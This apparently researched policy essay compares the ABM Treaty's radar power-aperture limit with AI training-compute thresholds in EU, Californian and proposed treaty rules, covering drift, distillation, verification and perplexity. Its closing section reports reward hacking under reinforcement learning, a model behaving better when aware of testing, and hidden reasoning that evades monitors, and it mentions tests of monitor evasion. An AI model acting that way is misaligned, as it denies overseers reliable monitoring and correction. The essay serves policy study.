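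A small model that learns from the output of a larger one raises a similar question. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes adding the larger model's training to the total, so that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations on the output of one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ would count as 5.1 × 10²⁵. Even the word "operation" needs a definition, because chips can work faster with less precise numbers. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) converts operations to a standard 16-bit format but never lets the conversion reduce the count, so a developer could not get under its limit by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. The 1972 negotiators left open the comparable questions of how to average a radar's power and which antenna to measure. Panda (2026) calls such definitions "really annoying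 (and critical)" in *Trust, but P(verify)*, which draws lessons for AI from nuclear verification.

### The thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act has the lower of the two main thresholds. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the version consolidated to 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

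The threshold settles most cases with little effort, but the Act allows for exceptions in both directions. Because the Act only presumes high capability, a provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also put a model below 10²⁵ in the same class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It covers models designed for general use and trained on broad data, and it counts the computation used in the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also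 publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, while a California State Assembly analysis describes smaller developers' duties as less stringent. The law protects whistleblowers, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027 and resemble California's law. The New York act uses the same combined threshold of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The Illinois law also places its main duties on large frontier developers, and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

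The 10²⁶ figure had already appeared in President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023. Companies had to tell the federal government about training runs above that size, describe how they secured the resulting models and share the results of safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the United States has no federal threshold of this kind.

### The case for compute as a proxy

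Heim and Koessler's argument depends on a chain of correlations. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which measures its errors in prediction. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong goals. These correlations are imperfect, and Heim and Koessler call compute only a "very crude proxy" for risk. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are more confident in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), citing a correlation of over 95 percent between training compute and scores on standard tests. But a correlation that high can come mostly from the gap between small and very large models, and it is less useful for distinguishing two models near a threshold.

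The practical advantages of a compute threshold are stronger. Developers plan large training runs in detail before paying for them, so they can calculate the compute in advance. A regulator can then require good security during training, when a thief could already steal a partly trained model. Capability tests come too late for that. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they settle for compute as "an available proxy" because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

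Compute is also hard to reduce without making the model worse. With a given training method, a developer who uses less compute to stay below a threshold gets a weaker model, which is what the regulator wanted. If regulation depended on a test instead, a developer could deliberately get a low score and still have the same model. Over time, better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute.

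The cost of compute keeps small companies and universities below the thresholds. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million. Their estimates assume a chip rental price they called optimistic and exclude staff and earlier experiments. The European Commission put the cost of a model at the 10²⁵ threshold in the tens of millions. This protection weakens as chips improve. If the number of operations per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, the rate Heim and Koessler cite, the cost of reaching a fixed threshold falls by 90 percent in about seven years.

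Large training runs need thousands of specialized chips, a great deal of electricity and big buildings. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that a few suppliers dominate key steps in making the chips, and that governments can deny users chips much more easily than data or algorithms. The ABM Treaty's negotiators had similar reasons for concentrating on radars instead of interceptors.

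Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should work as an "initial filter" that picks out a few models for closer study. The results of that study then determine which precautions the developer must take. They cite as a precedent the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks. The user count helps identify which platforms are worth assessing, even though it is a poor measure of whether they are harmful.

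More recent work mostly keeps compute as a measure, but only temporarily or for a different purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) expects regulators to adjust their thresholds continually and eventually to add tests of what models can do. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers training compute a defensible measure for two rival governments to monitor for now, but not a permanent proxy. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit a company's research instead of any single model. Independent auditors would check how the company divides its computing power, and the share used to make AI more capable would be capped. In their example, that share falls from 64 to 19 percent. A comparable radar rule would have limited the combined power-aperture product of a country's radars, which Agreed Statement F did not do.

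### Comparing the designs

The table sets the radar limit beside the two main laws and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| | Agreed Statement F | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured input | Mean power × antenna area | Training compute | Training compute | Training compute |
| Line | 3 million watt-square-meters | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²² and 10²⁴ operations |
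| Above the line | Deployment banned | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports | Transparency and incident reports, plus a risk framework for large companies | Approval needed above 10²², ban above 10²⁴ |
| Scope or exceptions | Phased arrays, except at ABM sites or test ranges or for early warning, space tracking or verification | General-purpose models | General-purpose models | Possible exceptions for activities such as safety tests and medical technology |
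| Who can change the number | Both governments together | European Commission | State legislature | Technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |

The radar limit and the compute thresholds both apply to a product, so very different radars or models can have the same value. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and so does a model with 10 trillion parameters trained on only 200 billion tokens of text. The second model would clearly be worse, because that is far too little text for its size. Developers have good reason to avoid such a poor balance, so among serious models compute is a better guide to capability than the formula alone suggests.

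Returns diminish steeply in both cases. Ten times the power-aperture product gives a radar 78 percent more search range. In an early scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues, one of those Heim and Koessler cite, loss falls roughly as the twentieth root of compute, so ten times the compute reduces it by about 11 percent. As with the radar limit, a developer therefore gains almost nothing by slightly exceeding the threshold, and small measurement errors do little harm. A twofold error in measuring compute changes the predicted loss by about 3 percent. Heim and Koessler similarly say that the exact counting method is not critical while the compute used in the largest runs is growing fourfold each year.

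As with radars, the size of these gains depends on what is measured. In AI, a small drop in loss can coincide with a sudden improvement at a particular task, at least when the test gives credit only for exactly correct answers. A regulator who tracked only loss could miss an important improvement of this kind.

Officials chose all these numbers with existing systems in mind, but not the same kind of system. The Commission says the AI Act's 10²⁵ was meant to capture the most advanced models so far, and no publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ when Biden signed his order. The three-million limit matched the Missile Site Radar, which was far from the largest radar of 1972 but could do the job the treaty was trying to restrict. AI lawmakers have no such reference model. They set their thresholds at the frontier because new dangers seemed most likely to appear there first. California's legislators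 acknowledged in their findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models behind the frontier may also become dangerous and require another law.

Both kinds of rule depend partly on purpose. Statement F covered every large phased-array radar and then exempted some uses. The AI laws cover only general-purpose models, so a system trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations solely to forecast the weather would fall outside SB 53. A regulator can check whether a model is that specialized by trying it on other tasks, which is easier than checking a claim that a radar is for tracking satellites. California's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The 1972 negotiators similarly exempted radars used for verification, because they wanted that government work to continue.

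### Duties instead of a ban

The main legal difference is that the AI Act sets conditions on models above its threshold instead of banning them. Statement F prohibited a large inland radar for air traffic control, but a company that trains a model with five times the Act's threshold may still sell it if the company carries out the required assessments and deals with the risks it finds.

Heim and Koessler argue that a cruder proxy should carry lighter and less final consequences. By that standard the radar limit looks badly designed, since it imposed an absolute ban based on a measure that captures little about tracking and nothing about computers or interceptors. But the ban disrupted very little in practice. It affected no radar that the United States planned to build, and air traffic controllers could manage with smaller ones. A ban on AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would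 stop products that companies already sell to millions of people. Lawmakers therefore have more reason to tolerate a crude measure when it only brings a model under scrutiny than when it triggers a ban.

Proposals for AI treaties resemble the radar limit more closely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which set a compute threshold above which training would be banned. The thresholds range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. In 1971 and 1972, the American position on the radar limit moved only from one million to three million. The spread in the AI thresholds suggests that the proposals' authors disagree about where the danger begins, and perhaps about how much useful AI they are willing to give up.

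The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute contains both rules the Americans considered for radars. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, as the treaty banned phased arrays above three million watt-square meters. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either could refuse. This resembles the mutual veto on large radars that the Pentagon proposed in 1971. The Joint Chiefs disliked giving the Soviet Union that power, and a Chinese veto over American training runs would probably meet the same objection.

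The draft also handles purpose more strictly than the ABM Treaty did. It treats any unauthorized development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever purpose the developer states. Statement F let each government decide for itself that a radar was for tracking satellites. Under the AI draft, a technical body would have to grant each exception, and either the United States or China could block it.

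Scher and colleagues would let the same body change the thresholds, with urgent changes taking effect immediately for 30 days. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that Miotti and Wasil would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review their thresholds. The AI Act requires the Commission to update its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, whereas the three-million limit on radars never changed.

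### Writers who draw on the ABM Treaty

Several writers on AI have cited the treaty as a precedent for its strategy, exit clause or monitoring, rather than for its radar limit. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite it as a case in which rivals chose to remain vulnerable to each other. They want something similar for AI, with each great power able to sabotage a rival's attempt to gain permanent dominance. In their scheme, the threat of sabotage would deter such attempts, as the threat of nuclear retaliation deterred attack in 1972.

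Daley doubts that the strategic comparison holds. He argues that some arms control agreements depended on both sides accepting parity, whereas a country that expects a lasting monopoly from winning the AI race has little reason to accept limits. He thinks the methods of arms control apply to AI better than its bargains do, and takes his main example from the failed 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is more hopeful about those methods, arguing that, with preparation, the secrecy, cost and legal problems of checking AI hardware would be no worse than ones nuclear inspectors have managed. Even if that is right, it answers only Daley's technical doubts and leaves open whether a country that expects a monopoly would accept limits.

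The ABM Treaty's ending is relevant to Finke's question in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) of how governments might one day relax a cap on training compute. He surveys past agreements, including the ABM Treaty, and finds that none specified when its purpose would be fulfilled. Like the ABM Treaty, his proposed agreement would let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, but with four months' notice instead of six. He chose four months partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. A large radar took years to build, so six months' notice in 1972 gave warning well before a country could complete new radars for a nationwide defense. Under Finke's proposal, a country could build a new data center during the notice period and use it as soon as its withdrawal took effect.

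Scher and colleagues cite other treaties as precedents for numerical limits, including the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the displacement of warships. They cite the ABM Treaty only as a precedent for the promise not to interfere with the other side's monitoring. Yet its radar rule resembles their proposal more closely than the test ban does. The 150-kiloton limit applied to the explosion itself, which was what the two governments wanted to restrict. Statement F, like a limit on training compute, restricted a technical input because of what someone might later do with the result.

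## Where the comparison with AI compute breaks down

Physics ties a radar's power-aperture product to its search range, so the relation was the same when the ABM Treaty ended as when it began. The capability that a given amount of training compute produces depends on the training method, which developers improve every year. A fixed compute threshold therefore allows more capable models as time passes.

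### How fast the threshold drifts

This drift is awkward to measure because AI models outgrow most tests within a year or two, so few tests can compare an early model with a late one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around the problem by combining 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 tests. Because the tests overlapped, they could place every model on one scale. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. They then related a model's capability, C, to its training compute, F:

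C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the training method. The estimate of k comes from three families of Llama models, because the members of each family shared a method and differed mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

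The table shows the effect on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The rates of four and twenty come from estimating k from a single Llama family, and the rate of nine comes from looking at the models with the best methods rather than the most capable models.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time until 10²⁵ operations do the work of 10²⁶ | Compute that does the same work after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 20 months | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
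| 6 times | 15 months | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 9 times | 13 months | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| 20 times | 9 months | 1.3 × 10²² |

President Biden's order adopted the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in October 2023. If the sixfold rate held from then, a developer could match the capability of a model at that threshold with about 4 × 10²³ operations by December 2026, far below even the European threshold of 10²⁵.

The work by Ho and colleagues is good evidence that thresholds drift but poor evidence of how fast. Their range for the rate runs from one, which would mean no drift, to fifty, and they assume that better methods help small and large runs equally.

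The radar limit became outdated much more slowly than a compute threshold does. For search it hardly changed in meaning, because designers could lower the product needed for a given range only by reducing noise and losses. Halving both would have cut the required product to a quarter, and AI developers make a fourfold improvement in about nine months at the sixfold annual rate. Tracking improved more because wavelengths shortened. For each watt-square-meter of product, the THAAD radars of 1996 got an echo about eight times as strong as the Missile Site Radar's from the same target at the same distance. That improvement took 24 years, compared with 14 months at the sixfold rate.

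According to the Chinese AI outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ in a single run, even if it put no limits on its own research. In that case, the American state laws that use this threshold would not cover some of the models they were written for. But some Claude models may have exceeded the threshold, so the disclosure doesn't show that Anthropic itself falls outside those laws.

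Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that the 10²⁶ threshold had already left an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face outside regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, since the company believes it trains more efficiently. But at the sixfold rate, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only 15 months of drift.

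A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Those projections are probably too high if other developers have used compute as sparingly as Anthropic. But a regulator could still have to examine dozens of large, ordinary models while a smaller, more capable one stays below the threshold.

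### Capability that the count misses

In the later rounds of training, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits this stage with the large gains in reasoning of OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that for a time it matched the gains from larger pre-training runs with a tiny fraction of the compute. California counts reinforcement learning toward its threshold, but when it uses so little compute, counting it changes the total only slightly. A run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations with 5 percent more for reinforcement learning totals 9.45 × 10²⁵, still below the threshold, although the model may be far better at mathematics or programming.

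The effect may show up in the overall pace of progress. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which suggests a connection, but other things changed in those years too.

Training on a larger model's output, known as distillation, takes even less compute. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens written by a larger model takes about 9 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the European threshold. If the larger model has 400 billion parameters, writing the text takes another 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which a regulator might or might not count. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of the calculation behind the sixfold figure. *Hardware-Level Governance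 of AI Compute* notes that adapting an existing capable model to a new purpose typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used for pre-training.

Users can also improve a model's answers by letting it work longer. A model with 200 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens. If it makes 10,000 attempts of that length at a problem and keeps the best, it uses 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, none of which count as training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a threshold could become as powerful as one above it this way. A rule that also counted these operations would be hard to write into law, because the total would depend on how somebody uses the model. However, without a lot of further research, an older model may be unable to make good use of 100,000 times as much computation.

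The radar limit had a loophole similar to longer reasoning in AI models, since operators could use early-warning data to aim a small radar. But the treaty prohibited testing ordinary radars in that role, whereas AI companies sell longer reasoning as a feature.

### A building and a training run

A radar's power-aperture product is a property of a structure that stands in one place for decades, whereas training compute is the amount of computation used in a run, which may be over in a month and leaves nothing that a satellite could photograph.

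Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run uses 40 percent of that capacity. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. In the same time, they could instead complete ten runs of 10²⁵ operations, either side by side on 10,000 chips each or one after another, or they could answer users' questions. Only the single large run would reach the Californian threshold, but the building, power lines and cooling equipment would look the same in all these cases, so satellite images would not distinguish them.

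Photographs can still help rule out large training runs, much as a small power supply could show that a radar was legal. A site with only 1,000 such chips would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶, about 290 days to reach 10²⁵, and 29 days to reach 10²⁴, the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training. Each time drift forces a regulator to lower the threshold, smaller sites become relevant, and there are many more of them.

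### How outsiders estimate training compute

Developers generally keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders have to estimate it from the hardware or the size of the model. For GPT-4.5, *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* assumes that 100,000 H100 chips ran for three months at 40 percent of their capacity, which gives about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. These inputs are all guesses. If the chips ran for two months at 30 percent, the total falls to about 1.6 × 10²⁶.

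The other method multiplies parameters by tokens, and outsiders have to infer both. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, estimated the size of Anthropic's Opus 4 models partly from their price and probable running cost. Nesov guessed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which gives 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov revised this to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, in a discussion under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. The new figures give 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the estimate fell from three times the Californian threshold to below it.

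Nesov traced the error to several assumptions, including how efficiently the chips ran and whether Anthropic had trained the model with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. The revised figure is also a guess. Anthropic said that outsiders usually estimate too high but did not publish the compute of each model, so nobody outside the company can calculate the average error. The fourfold error is similar to the fivefold overestimate of the Bar Lock radar's power, but the CIA could correct the radar estimate with a measurement from the air, whereas Nesov had to wait for a statement from Anthropic.

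### Firms that report their own figures

The ABM Treaty bound two governments that distrusted each other and had satellites and large intelligence agencies. Compute thresholds mostly bind companies, which calculate the figure themselves and report the result to a regulator.

A regulator can demand an AI company's records, question its staff and fine it for a false report. The CIA could do none of this to the Soviet defense ministry. But the regulator usually knows much less than the company about how to interpret the records, and it has no second source as independent as a photograph.

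Outside experts can help, though so far they have depended on the companies' consent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the details could help other developers move faster. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that the redactions existed. Anthropic also publishes some measurements, including how it divides its computing power. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organizations the same kind of access as Anthropic's own risk staff, so that they can verify such figures.

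Proposals for stronger checks start with the hardware. Governments would register large stocks of chips, inspectors would visit data centers, and the chips or their owners would record how long the chips ran and for whom. If the records showed 10²⁶ operations in a month and the developer had declared one run of 3 × 10²⁵, an inspector could ask about the rest. Those operations might have come from experiments, users' requests or an undeclared run, and the inspector would need access to the software to tell which.

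Efficiency gains also weaken these checks. One proposed agreement, Plan A, would make advances in training methods public, on the assumption that inspectors were monitoring every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. BackslashN feared that if frontier models need so little compute, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough. Nesov replied that this depends on how capable a model must be to be dangerous. If a model as capable as Claude Fable 5 once took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and new methods are three times as efficient, a secret project would still need 10²⁶ to match it. That is reassuring for now, but another threefold gain would lower the figure to about 3 × 10²⁵.

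### The critics and the usual replies

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against these laws in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) and expected thresholds written into law to fail. Efficiency gains since then have strengthened that argument.

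Defenders of compute thresholds mostly reply, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) does, that compute is only a first filter for deciding which models to evaluate. This answers the complaint that some large models are harmless well enough, because a harmless model can pass the evaluation. It is a poor answer to drift, because a dangerous model below the threshold is never evaluated unless a regulator can bring it in by another route, as the European Commission can, and knows enough about the model to do so.

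Legislators could instead update the threshold, but they would first have to decide what it is for. If they are worried about a danger that stays the same, such as a model's ability to help someone make a known weapon, they would have to divide the threshold by about six every year to keep covering models of the same capability. Three such cuts would take it from 10²⁵ to about 4.6 × 10²². A training run of that size would cost roughly $32,000 at the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, which many university groups could afford. If legislators are worried about unfamiliar dangers that appear first in the leading models, they could cover only those models, and might have to raise the threshold as the largest runs grew.

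Heim and Koessler see more promise in "effective compute", which adjusts the count of operations for more efficient methods. If methods have become six times as efficient since a reference year, a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations would count as 1.2 × 10²⁶. But the multiplier would be hard to agree on. With the range that Ho and colleagues found for a single year, the same run could count as anywhere from 2 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁷, and a company would have an incentive to argue for the low end.

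Heim and Koessler also argue that regulators don't have to choose between compute thresholds and capability thresholds, since they can use both. Adding capability tests is probably the best of the replies, because it deals directly with efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning. But the tests are becoming less useful, a problem METR's researchers report in their update on models' ability to do AI research, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

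### Perplexity as another yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers compare their models by a different number, perplexity, and use it in shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token of unseen text. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of four, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's loss, so the two measures carry the same information.

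OpenAI measured a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

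Perplexity avoids part of the drift. A better pre-training method lowers the loss, and therefore perplexity, even if the compute stays the same. For that reason a METR employee, speaking personally, called perplexity a better guide than compute alone, as quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026). Perplexity is also a property of the finished model, as the power-aperture product is of a finished radar, and an inspector with access to the model could measure it again.

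However, loss is hard to compare between companies, because they test on different texts and divide those texts into tokens differently. Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has one of 0.761, but the gap does not show which model is better. A shared limit on loss would need a common set of texts, which somebody would have to keep secret so that developers could not train on it.

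In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's in return, but saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The first is that loss does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests using the method of Ho and colleagues.

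| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Loss therefore gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (Kaplan, quoted in Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Across three versions of Claude Sonnet, scores likewise rose from 130 to 140.5 while the loss stayed at 0.279.

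Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make the loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, since customers do not pay for low loss. It could change how it adjusts the model late in training, or train partly toward a different objective, and reinforcement learning would still produce an equally good product. A developer who stays below a compute limit at least gives up something useful.

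The third objection is about safety. If a limit applied only to pre-training, companies would probably train smaller models with more reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores by the wrong means. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, Anthropic found less misaligned behavior in the larger ones, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan treats this as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. There is also evidence against the objection, since OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

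The first two objections are the strongest, and they apply to using loss as the only limit. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to 机器之心, evaluators inside the companies would check these figures on unreleased models, and a company would wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model in its own capabilities research.
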